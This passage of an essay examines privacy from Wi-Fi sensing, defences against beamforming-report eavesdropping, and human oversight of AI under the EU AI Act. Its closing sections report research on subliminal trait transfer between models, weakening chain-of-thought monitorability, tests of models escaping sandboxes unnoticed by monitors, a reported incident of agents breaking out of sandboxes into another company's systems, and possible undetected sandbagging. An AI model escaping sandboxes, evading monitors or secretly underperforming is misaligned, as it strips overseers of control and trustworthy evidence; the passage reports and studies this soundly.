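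Later work has proposed defences but has not settled the matter. *Path to Diversity* (Wang and colleagues, January 2026) still lists altered beams and "friendly jamming" as future work. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) describes a further danger for devices with only one antenna. Such a device's CSI at each frequency is a single row of numbers, so the matrix **U** that it discards is just 1, and the report gives away nearly all of the CSI. An attacker can reconstruct the CSI with a formula and use it against systems that recognise people or devices by their radio signals.

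### Hiding the reports from outsiders

A router can disguise the reports without any change to the devices that send them. It multiplies its training signal by a secret matrix **Q**, which it picks at random for each measurement. **Q** has to be unitary, which means that it mixes the antennas' signals without changing their total power. The device knows nothing about **Q**, so it measures **HQ** where it would otherwise have measured **H**. Since **H** = **UΣV**†,

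**HQ** = **UΣ**(**Q**†**V**)†

and the device reports **Q**†**V**. The router multiplies this by **Q** and recovers **V**, the beam directions it needs. An eavesdropper who doesn't know **Q** sees angles that jump about at random. The main cost is a little extra rounding error.

If the router used the same **Q** at every frequency, an eavesdropper could cancel it out by comparing the reports for two frequencies. The average signal quality in each report stays readable in any case, because **Q** doesn't affect it. Han and colleagues argue that a better-equipped listener can get around scrambled training signals by comparing the wave that comes straight from the transmitter with the wave that bounces off a body. The defence also works only against outsiders, because the router's owner knows **Q**.

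### Making the reports less accurate

A device normally rounds each angle to the nearest value on a fixed grid. If it uses 6 bits, the grid has 64 values 5.6 degrees apart, and an angle of 46.5 degrees becomes 45. Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback*, propose that the device choose at random between the two nearest values. It reports the nearer one with probability

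*p* = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the device reports 45 degrees about 52% of the time and 50.6 degrees about 48% of the time. The typical error roughly doubles, from 1.6 to 3.2 degrees.

This hides where an angle lies between two grid values, but not which two values it lies between. When a person moves, the angles can cross many grid values, and in the researchers' simulations the pattern over time still resembled the original. The researchers therefore propose a stronger version that sometimes reports more distant values. It disguises the pattern better but misdirects the beam more.

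They simulated an eavesdropper who uses the reports to judge whether the device's owner is stationary, walking, jogging or running. The table shows what happens as the device replaces more of its angles with random nearby values on the grid. Random guessing among the four activities would be wrong 75% of the time.

| Angles replaced | Eavesdropper's errors | Average beam strength, compared with ideal |
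|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 99% |
| 30% | Over 50% | Over 75% |
| All | About 73% | About 54% |

The loss matters most on weak connections. If a connection needs 90% of the ideal beam strength, replacing 70% of the angles makes about 80% of packets fail. A connection that needs only half the ideal strength loses fewer than 40% of packets, even if the device replaces every angle.

The simulation doesn't show that noise would protect a passer-by, because the simulated person carries the device and the eavesdropper tries to learn a speed, not an identity. The mathematical guarantee also weakens with repetition. At ε = 0.1, one report can shift the odds between two neighbouring possibilities by at most 11%. The total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of reports, so after 10,000 reports it is about 10. Seif and colleagues call this well controlled, but an ε of 10 guarantees very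 little, since it allows the odds to shift by a factor of up to 22,000. At the rate recorded in Karlsruhe, about ten reports a second, a device would send 10,000 reports in 17 minutes.

### Moving beams, false echoes and coarser data

A different defence is needed against an eavesdropper who measures the router's signal directly, without using the reports. *Physical-Layer Privacy via Randomized Beamforming Against Adversarial Wi-Fi Sensing* (Cominelli, Shahcheraghi and colleagues, 2024) describes BeamDancer, a system that keeps changing the router's beam at random, so the eavesdropper can't separate the changes a person causes from those the router causes. It runs on ordinary Wi-Fi chips. In a laboratory, the researchers trained software to work out which of eight spots a person was standing on. Slight randomisation made no difference, but with full randomisation the software did no better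 than guessing.

They measured how randomisation affected packet delivery in the laboratory, a classroom and a corridor. When the router and the receiving device had a clear line of sight, more than 96% of packets arrived on average, even at full randomisation. When both were behind concrete pillars, full randomisation reduced the share from 94% to 68%. Half randomisation reduced it only to 85% but gave weaker protection. These are the most realistic measurements of any defence described here, although they tested privacy only in the laboratory and none of the sites was a home or a busy café.

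BeamDancer's main weakness is that Cominelli and colleagues did not address attacks based on the beamforming reports, reasoning that the reporting device might move around the room. A year later, Todt and colleagues identified people from the reports of devices that stayed in place. A router would therefore need to protect both its beam and the reports.

Residents can also add hardware. A reconfigurable intelligent surface is a panel of small elements, each of which shifts the phase of the waves it reflects. Software can adjust the elements constantly to create reflections that an eavesdropper confuses with a person's. Han and colleagues mention rotating fans as another way to disturb the signal. Unlike a sign or a register, such equipment lets a household refuse sensing without the cooperation of the router's manufacturer. But it costs money, may need to be synchronised with the router,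 and doesn't protect people in the street. It could also interfere with sensing the household wants, such as a fall detector.

For 6G, Han and colleagues propose that the transmitter create false echoes. It spreads its power unevenly across frequencies in a regular pattern, which makes ghost targets appear at regular distances on the eavesdropper's radar. The intended receiver knows exactly what the transmitter sent and can filter out the ghosts, though this makes its measurement noisier. Some earlier designs required the network to know the eavesdropper's radio channel, which is unrealistic when the eavesdropper is silent. This design does not need that information, but the evidence for it comes from calculations and simulations.

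A simpler option for an honest operator is to record less. Günlü and colleagues sort sensing data into three levels (location, behaviour and physiology) and suggest that a network could be limited to one of them when it is installed. But data with little spatial detail can still identify people by how it changes over time, as happened with the Karlsruhe recordings. A system that only needs to count people should also limit detail over time, for example by reporting one number a minute and deleting the raw measurements. People would still have to trust the operator to do this, or an auditor to check.

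### Can a gadget detect the sensor?

Detectors sold for finding hidden cameras mostly use one of two methods. A lens finder shines a light and looks for the glint that comes back through a camera's lens. A radio detector looks for transmissions, so it can reveal a wireless camera or an active radar if it covers the right frequency, but many cheap detectors do not cover 60 GHz. A thermal camera that stores its recordings internally can defeat both methods, because it transmits nothing and its lens is usually made of germanium, which blocks visible light.

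A passive radio listener is harder still to find. Cominelli and colleagues note that an eavesdropper who only receives Wi-Fi can stay fully hidden, even outside the building. Radio receivers leak a faint signal from their own circuits, which police have used to find radar detectors in cars where the devices are banned. But a laptop's leakage is weak, and every phone and laptop in a café contains a similar receiver, so even a perfect detector would point to all the customers. Radio signals would not reveal which laptop was also recording everyone's beamforming reports, because that depends on its software.

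### Letting someone else inspect

An inspector with legal powers can demand the contract, examine the software and its logs, and question the staff, all without having to find the sensor. This makes public inspection the best substitute for noticing when the operator is a company or a city. The inspector might be a regulator, an independent auditor or an elected council. A regulator can stop only what the law forbids, but a council can often refuse a lawful sensor because residents don't want it, as San Diego's dispute over its streetlights suggests.

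In August 2013 the press reported that a company called Renew had fitted 12 recycling bins in the City of London with devices that recorded the Wi-Fi signals of passing phones, so that it could recognise the same phone again. The City of London Corporation, the local authority, told the company to stop immediately, which it did, and referred the matter to Britain's privacy regulator. Hardly any passers-by could have noticed the devices, so the authority refused on their behalf. But it acted after journalists had drawn attention to a technology that Renew was promoting to advertisers, and a company that kept quiet about its tracking might have continued for much longer.

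Public bodies can also act against silent eavesdroppers indirectly, by regulating the equipment whose signals they exploit. A rule that routers must encrypt or scramble their beamforming reports would protect everyone within range, including people who don't know the reports exist. The European Union might be able to do this under its Radio Equipment Directive, which since August 2025 has required internet-connected radio equipment to protect personal data and privacy. However, the wording refers to "the user and … the subscriber", and a passer-by is neither.

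### Does delegation replace consent?

A critic can object that inspection by a public body replaces a person's consent with somebody else's judgement. The body may approve a sensor she would have refused, or forbid one she would have accepted. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board that had used facial recognition to record one class's attendance. The school had relied on consent, but the authority ruled the consent invalid because the pupils depended on the school. The decision protected pupils from pressure, but it also overrode any who didn't mind.

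Defenders can reply that a substitute takes nothing away from people in a street, because they cannot consent individually there. A beam covers everyone on the pavement, so one person's refusal would either stop the sensing for all of them or have no effect. A system would also have to recognise someone in order to exempt them. If nobody decides on people's behalf, the operator, who has the most to gain, decides alone.

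The reply is convincing about who should decide, but it does not show that they will decide well. Passers-by have reason to trust a public body only if it can refuse a sensor, publishes what it approved and why, and hears complaints from people who had no vote. Its approval should also expire, so that people who learn of the sensor later can object before it is renewed. The reply does not apply to offices and care homes, where the operator can ask each person and switch the sensor off for those who decline. There, the operator should need an inspector's approval and should still ask each person.

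## Can people oversee an AI system that perceives what they cannot?

An inspector can decide whether a care home may use radar, but someone else has to decide how to respond to each alarm. A care worker might get a phone alert that a resident has fallen, and a police officer might get one that a man's gait matches a wanted person's. The care worker can't perceive the radio echoes behind the alert, and the officer can watch the man walk but can't see the match. Like the woman outside the café, these overseers can't perceive the signal that matters, but unlike her they know that the system exists and have the authority to act on its output or ignore it.

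### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, takes the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. It uses this purpose to derive four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. The table applies them to the police officer.

| Condition | What it requires | The officer with a gait alert |
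|---|---|---|
| Access to the relevant facts | Knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it | Missing, because the officer can't tell whether the match is right |
| Power to intervene | Being able to change what the system does, or its effects | Present, if the officer may ignore the alert |
| Self-control | Being able to choose an action and carry it out | Present, unless the officer is exhausted or has stopped paying attention |
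| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk | Present, unless the officer mainly wants more arrests |

The other three conditions can't make up for the missing one. An officer who can dismiss any alert but can't tell which alerts are correct will dismiss them at random or out of prejudice about who looks like a criminal.

But overseers don't need perfect knowledge. Sterz and colleagues require only that they know enough for the task, and they can be ignorant of much of what the system does. The care worker can find out whether the resident is on the floor by walking down the corridor to room 12, without understanding radar echoes. The officer needs to find out who the man is, which takes longer and involves stopping him. When people can't perceive what a system senses, they can't check its conclusion in the usual way, by examining the evidence it came from. Oversight then depends on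 whether the overseer has another way to find out, and enough time to use it.

### How the facts get lost

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. The paper treats monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers collect cues that something is wrong until they have enough evidence to act. This works only if the cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly.

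Human oversight fails at different points for different sensors. With Wi-Fi sensing, the overseer usually has no access to the cues, because the screen shows a name and a score, and the underlying angles would mean nothing to them. With gait recognition, the overseer can watch the video, but nobody can pick out the pattern that produced the match. Thermal images are visible but easy to misinterpret. The dots on a radar display made people at the station gate less worried than they should have been.

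In one of the framework's examples, software marks a suspected bleed on a head scan and gives its probability. The radiologist looks at the marked area, compares it with earlier scans and the patient's symptoms, and overrides the software if it is wrong. The radiologist can examine the same evidence as the software and knows what a bleed looks like, as an overseer normally would.

The framework also separates three layers of oversight. The radiologist and the police officer work in real time, one case at a time. Senior staff and engineers look for patterns over weeks or months, and compliance officers and regulators enforce the rules. Someone who reviews hundreds of alerts can discover an error that is not apparent in any single one, so others in the organisation may catch errors that the real-time overseer cannot.

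Organisations often still give the job of oversight to the person on the spot. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic, with overseers as scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused. This is unfair by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person is morally responsible only if they had access to the facts, power to intervene and self-control. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than those who had one.

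### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
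2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
5. stop the system safely.

Sterz and colleagues point out that this list never mentions the system's input. The omission hardly matters for a program that ranks job applications, since the overseer can read the applications, but it matters a great deal for a radar. A care worker may know what "fall, 87% confidence" means, and so meet the third requirement, without knowing whether it is true.

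Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The organisation that uses the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for the police, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so the officer at the station may have nobody to ask. (A separate rule in Article 26 forbids the police to take a decision that harms someone legally *solely* on the output of a search of stored recordings.)

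The two-person rule covers gait. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives as an example a gait system that compares CCTV footage with templates recorded earlier. Telling people about the system isn't enough to take it out of the category. They would have to take an active part, for instance by deliberately stepping up to a sensor. A provider also can't escape the high-risk rules merely by putting a human in the process.

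Thermal cameras that only detect people, such as those that count occupied train seats or spot trespassers on the track, fall outside the category. A radar that detects falls without recognising anyone should too, so the rule would let one care worker act alone. This is sensible, since a second opinion would delay help and a false alarm would at worst cause an unnecessary walk. The draft also exempts software that follows a suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and "body outline", if it doesn't extract or match biometric features. This exemption is harder to apply because gait recognition usually starts from a silhouette, so a supplier could argue about whether its software uses an outline or a biometric template.

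### What can two people verify?

Two people checking a face match can compare two photographs, but even trained people make mistakes at this. For a gait match, they could watch two videos of someone walking, though the forensic analyst Ivan Birch doubts that anyone can identify a person from such footage. For a Wi-Fi match, they would have to compare two lists of angles.

Official guidance doesn't resolve this yet. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), tells providers to include a procedure for separate verification by two people, but its section on biometric identification doesn't describe what they should check. Recital 73 of the Act allows one of the two to be the system's operator, and suggests that an automatic record of both verifications in the system's logs could be enough, although such a record wouldn't show what either person checked. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines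 on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) covers which systems are high-risk, and mentions that further guidance on human oversight was in preparation. It adds that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish reviewers who miss a failure because they are fallible from those who miss it because they lack the understanding to find it. Adding a second reviewer helps only when the cause is fallibility, so a second officer doesn't help if neither officer can perceive a gait match.

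In the earlier example, only two of the system's twelve alerts, or 17%, are right. Suppose two officers check every alert, and the police stop someone only if both confirm the match. If the officers can't tell good matches from bad and each confirms half at random, both will confirm, on average, 2.5 of the ten false alerts and 0.5 of the two true ones. The police stop fewer people, but still only 17% of those they stop are the right ones. If the officers trust the system and confirm every alert, the police stop the same people they would have stopped without the check.

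The wording of the rule allows a better reading. It requires people to verify the *identification*, which is the claim that this man is the wanted person, but they can use evidence other than his gait. One officer could compare his face with a photograph, and the other could check whether the wanted person is already in prison or is a different height. On this reading, an organisation with no evidence apart from the sensor's output couldn't verify the match and would have to drop it. The Commission should adopt this reading in its guidance, because under any other the rule wouldn't protect anyone from a radio system.

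### X-rays that doctors and software read differently

An overseer who can see all the evidence may still miss what an AI system detects in it. The clearest demonstration comes from medical imaging, where the expert and the software examine the same image.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists know of no sign in an X-ray that reveals it. The researchers used several collections of chest X-rays, images of hands and spines, CT scans and mammograms, and also tested models on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The models' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

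The models might have relied on factors correlated with race, such as weight or illness, so the researchers tested how well such factors predicted race by themselves. Body mass index scored 0.55, the pattern of diseases 0.61 and breast density 0.61, all far below the models' scores.

The researchers also altered the images to find out which parts carried the information about race. One filter removed fine detail and left a blur, while another removed the broad shapes and left only faint texture. Models trained on the filtered images could still predict race after the second filter had erased every recognisable structure and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Cropping the images and adding noise didn't remove the ability either, and no single part of the body accounted for it.

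Later work has explained some of this. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects the predictions, and that this effect partly reflects biases in the original datasets. So the models may be detecting some differences in how hospitals imaged patients, as well as differences in the patients' bodies. Nobody has yet fully explained the signal.

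A diagnostic model can encode a patient's race without using it to make the diagnosis, as Glocker and colleagues (2023) stressed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that diagnostic models do use demographic shortcuts. Correcting the shortcuts made the models fairer on data like their training data, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals.

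A radiologist who reviewed such a model's diagnoses one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the problem, because each image looks normal and each mistake looks ordinary. The researchers couldn't see the cue either, but they found the problem because they had the patients' recorded race and could compare results for whole groups.

### A second sensor of another kind

People with type 1 diabetes already oversee a system whose input they can't perceive. An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose according to a glucose sensor on the skin, and the sensor can read too low when the wearer lies on it. According to Gaube and colleagues, users compare the reading with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating. If the two don't match, they can prick a finger, test a drop of blood and override the pump.

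The fingerstick lets people check the level of glucose in the blood again. It works because it is quick and because the pressure that misleads the skin sensor doesn't affect it. That independence matters more than the number of sensors. In the station example, suppose a face matcher checks the twelve gait alerts, confirms 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. That leaves 1.8 true alerts and 0.5 false ones, so 78% of the confirmed alerts are right, compared with 17% of the original twelve. But if the second system compares body shape, it may be fooled by the same strangers, because gait software already relies partly on build. If it also confirms 90% of the true alerts but wrongly confirms half of the false ones, five false alerts remain and only 26% of the confirmed alerts are right.

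Checking a sensor against a second source can also intrude on the person being observed. A care home that puts a camera in the bedroom to check the radar gives up the privacy that was the reason for choosing radar. It would be better to send a care worker, who can knock before entering. The officer's best second source is probably an identity document, but to see it the officer must stop a man who is more likely than not unknown to the police.

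A second source that people consult only after an alert also can't reveal what the first one missed. If a resident falls and the radar doesn't respond, nobody goes to the room. The care home can check every alarm it receives and still not know how many falls the radar missed.

### Trials with known answers

The home can check for missed falls by having a member of staff lie down on the floor at a time the night shift doesn't know, while the manager records whether the alarm sounds. A station can run a similar test by asking enrolled volunteers and people who aren't enrolled to walk through. Overseers can learn from these tests how often the system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong in a particular case.

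Small trials provide only weak evidence of accuracy. A system that detects all 30 staged falls in a trial could still miss nearly one in ten real falls, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same level that a gait system falsely matches fewer than 1% of strangers, the operator needs to test about 300 strangers without a false match. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000, again without a false match. The trial also has to resemble real use. Healthy staff lying down carefully don't move the way frail residents do when they fall, and a gait test in July provides little evidence of how well the system recognizes people in winter coats.

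Trials can test the overseers too. AESIA suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether people notice. This is a good remedy for complacency when the overseer is able to notice the errors. If the overseer has no second source to check the outputs against, the test shows only that they can't do the job, which is worth knowing before the system goes into use.

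Good trials let overseers judge a system's accuracy without taking the supplier's word for it, but they still have to trust the people who designed the trial and assume that conditions haven't changed since. That trust and that assumption are easier to accept when an independent body publishes its method and repeats the test.

### Explanations and a second AI

AI software could explain its advice by highlighting the part of the signal that mattered most, or by describing what would have changed its answer. Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations have limited effect and don't guarantee understanding, though they may appear to give the overseer direct access to the evidence. They cite a study on choosing job candidates in which explanations didn't reduce the damage done by incorrect AI advice, which is when overseers most need help. They also cite a study in which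 doctors who weren't specialists did benefit from explained advice on X-rays when the advice was correct.

For a gait match, a highlighted silhouette would show where the software found its evidence, but not whether that evidence was good. The explanation is also software output, and may not accurately describe how the system reached its answer. An explanation helps if it contains a claim that the overseer can check by other means. If the explanation is that the match depends mostly on a height of about 1.90 metres, an officer who can see that the man is much shorter has reason to doubt the match. Nobody at the station could use an explanation that the match depends on angles 112 to 140.

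A second AI can check far more alerts than a person can, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. But a checker that receives the same signal can't get more information about the man than the signal contains, and it may make the same mistakes as the first system. The ten similar face matchers that Pangelinan and colleagues tested sometimes made the same mistakes as one another.

A checker is more useful if it has a different job, such as warning that the furniture has moved since the radar was last calibrated or that the video is too dark for a reliable match. Whatever its job, somebody has to find out how often the checker is right, which again requires a trial with known answers. Without one, the overseer is only trusting a second program instead of the first. This is harder when the supervised AI could try to mislead the checker or when the AI's reasoning is hidden.

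### When is it reasonable to trust an instrument?

A critic could say that all this asks too much, since people rely every day on instruments they can't check by eye. Nobody can smell carbon monoxide, but it would be foolish to ignore the alarm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's speedometer, which measures speed better than the driver can judge it. Air traffic controllers direct aircraft they never see. If a driver doesn't need to perceive the wheels turning, the critic could argue, an officer doesn't need to perceive a gait match.

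The critic is right that perception isn't the test, but these instruments have earned their trust in ways that a new sensing system may not have:

- **Someone has compared them with an independent measure.** Laboratories test carbon monoxide alarms in known concentrations of gas, and under the European standard an alarm must sound within three minutes at 300 parts per million.
- **The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.** Carbon monoxide is the same gas in every kitchen, whereas a person's walk changes with shoes, luggage, injury and camera angle.
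- **Errors tend to come to light.** A driver with a faulty speedometer will notice other traffic, roadside speed displays or a fine. Air traffic controllers compare the radar with pilots' reports and have basic backup systems.
- **The response suits the likely error.** Leaving the house for a false carbon monoxide alarm costs little, while a wrongful arrest can cost someone their job.

A well-established instrument can give misleading readings for a group of people for years. A pulse oximeter, the clip that hospitals put on a patient's finger, estimates the oxygen in the blood from the light that passes through the finger. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of arterial blood. Among patients whose oximeter showed an acceptable 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements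 from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A nurse could not have seen the error on the display. The researchers could find it because hospitals had also taken blood samples, which could be compared with the readings for each group. An instrument's average accuracy can hide errors like this, so reliance on it has to be justified for the people it will measure.

By these standards, a care home can come to trust a fall detector. Staff learn within minutes whether an alarm was right, and a false alarm causes them little trouble. Gait recognition of strangers in a station meets the standards much less well. Officers may discover that they stopped the wrong man, but they will rarely learn about a wanted person who walked past undetected, and wanted people have a reason to change how they walk. Wi-Fi identification is even further from meeting the standards because it works poorly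 in new rooms and on strangers.

Oversight of the fall detector depends on the home continuing to check it. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI can lose the expertise they need to oversee it. They can also lose the routines that provide independent evidence. If a home ends its night rounds because the radar works so well, it loses its best way of finding residents whose falls the radar missed.

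## Can people oversee an AI system that acts or reasons where they cannot see?

The radar in a care home measures residents but isn't designed to influence them. An AI system can influence people through details they don't notice, pass a trait to another system in data that looks meaningless, or reach an answer without writing down how. Researchers have produced all three effects in experiments, though people's fears usually go well beyond the findings.

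### Influence that people don't notice

The fear of subliminal influence is older than AI. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary announced that a cinema had sold more popcorn and Coca-Cola after flashing messages on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted he had too little data for the result to mean anything.

The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques, but Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are met:

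1. An AI system uses techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Their purpose or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

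The Act's preamble mentions images, sounds and video that people cannot perceive. It adds that the harm may build up over time and that the company need not have intended it. The ban has applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The best-known evidence that software can find such images comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Engineers already knew that tiny changes to a picture's pixels, which people see as a little noise at most, could make image-recognition software mistake an elephant for a clock. The researchers tested whether such changes also affect people. They made two versions of the same photograph, for example of a vase, and altered one so that software would classify it as a cat and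 the other as a truck. Participants looked at both for as long as they liked and chose the more catlike one.

Neither picture looked like a cat, so people unaffected by the changes would have chosen each version half the time. Participants chose the "cat" version reliably more often, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The effect was small, and the set-up was good at revealing small effects. Participants had to choose between two versions of one picture, with no other reason to prefer either. Someone who glances at an advertisement has many other reasons for what they buy. The experiment didn't test whether such changes can alter a purchase or a vote, which is what people fear.

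Related methods can also help people. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to choose practice images for novices and alter them so that each category was easier to recognise. The alterations could be visible. Novices trained this way to classify skin lesions and tissue samples were between 33% and 72% more accurate on unaltered images than those who trained normally. A ban on every such technique would have covered this one too, which is a good reason for the law to require harm.

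The third condition is hard to prove in any one person's case. Suppose 50 of every 100 people would buy a product anyway, and an imperceptible change to its picture raises that to 55. A randomised comparison could establish the effect, but nobody, including the buyers, could tell which five had changed their minds. A regulator is therefore much better placed than a customer to show that the change had an effect. It can also demand the original picture and subtract it from the published one to reveal every altered pixel.

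### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the "student", on text that another model, the "teacher", has written. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this can transfer more than the text contains. In their main experiment they:

1. instructed a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls;
2. asked it to continue lists of numbers;
3. threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers in the expected format;
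4. trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists;
5. asked this student, in many different wordings, for its favourite animal.

The model answered "owl" about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change. A follow-up, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), describes a student that learned from a cat-loving teacher's numbers and answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

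A preference for owls is harmless, but the researchers also used a teacher that they had trained to write insecure code. Such training tends to make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The students gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. The original model gave no harmful answers, and students of comparable harmless teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

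Reading the data more carefully would not have helped. An AI classifier couldn't reliably detect the trait in the lists, and a model given the lists in its prompt, rather than trained on them, didn't pick it up.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. It worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues say started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern.

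Suppose that teacher and student both start with the weights *θ*₀, and that acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student trains to copy the teacher's output on that input, one ordinary training step moves its weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number. The product of this step with Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

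Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, even if it is a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The theorem covers only a single small step of training, so it doesn't show that the trait will become strong over a full course of training. Later work suggests that the transfer is fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced it to a small number of places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different words. The transfer mostly disappeared when they left those places out of the training, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

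*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that adapts a model with less computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. If LoRA is responsible, developers could avoid the problem by training differently. But the paper concentrates on models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, and many of the original results came from that service. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA either.

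The experiments show that a trait can pass unseen between closely related models when one trains largely on the other's output. Because companies train new models on text from older ones, a model with dangerous tendencies might pass them to its successors. Some researchers also worry that models could deliberately hide messages to one another in ordinary text. To prevent accidental transfer, an overseer doesn't need to be able to read the signal, only to know which model produced the data and keep a suspect model's output out of the training data of closely related models.

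An overseer can also look inside the student model for the effects of its training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in a model before and after further training, including in models that had undergone subliminal learning. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The method needs the model's weights from before and after the training, which the developer has but outsiders often don't.

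### Reasoning that isn't written down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a radar, they give overseers a readable account of how they reached a conclusion. A second AI usually reads this account, because there is far too much text for people. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from most of the leading AI companies argued that this works because a model needs the text as working memory on hard problems, and so can't easily leave out the important steps. They also called this opportunity for oversight fragile.

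An incident in July 2026 suggests how useful it can be to monitor an AI's written reasoning. OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what software can reach, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's judgement that its present monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

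Such monitors depend on models writing down what matters, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that models need to do so less and less. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. The table combines AISI's results, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), with a test from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

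| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that obeyed an instruction about what it could contain or how to write it | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
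| Escapes from the weakest simulated sandbox without an alarm, as a share of attempts | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The minutes in the first row measure how hard the problems were, not how long the model took. AISI had little time for testing when it first assessed Astra, and it warned that some of the problems might have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the estimate. Even a much lower figure would be a large increase.

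The result in the last row is less alarming than it looks. AISI told the models to escape, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and used a monitor that saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

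These tests show what models can do when asked to avoid a monitor. AISI gives no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use. OpenAI says that its own concerns rest largely on the same kind of test, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. This is somewhat reassuring, but part of the evidence for good behaviour comes from reading the model's reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI also doubts that it would reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming on a test.

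### Will visible reasoning last?

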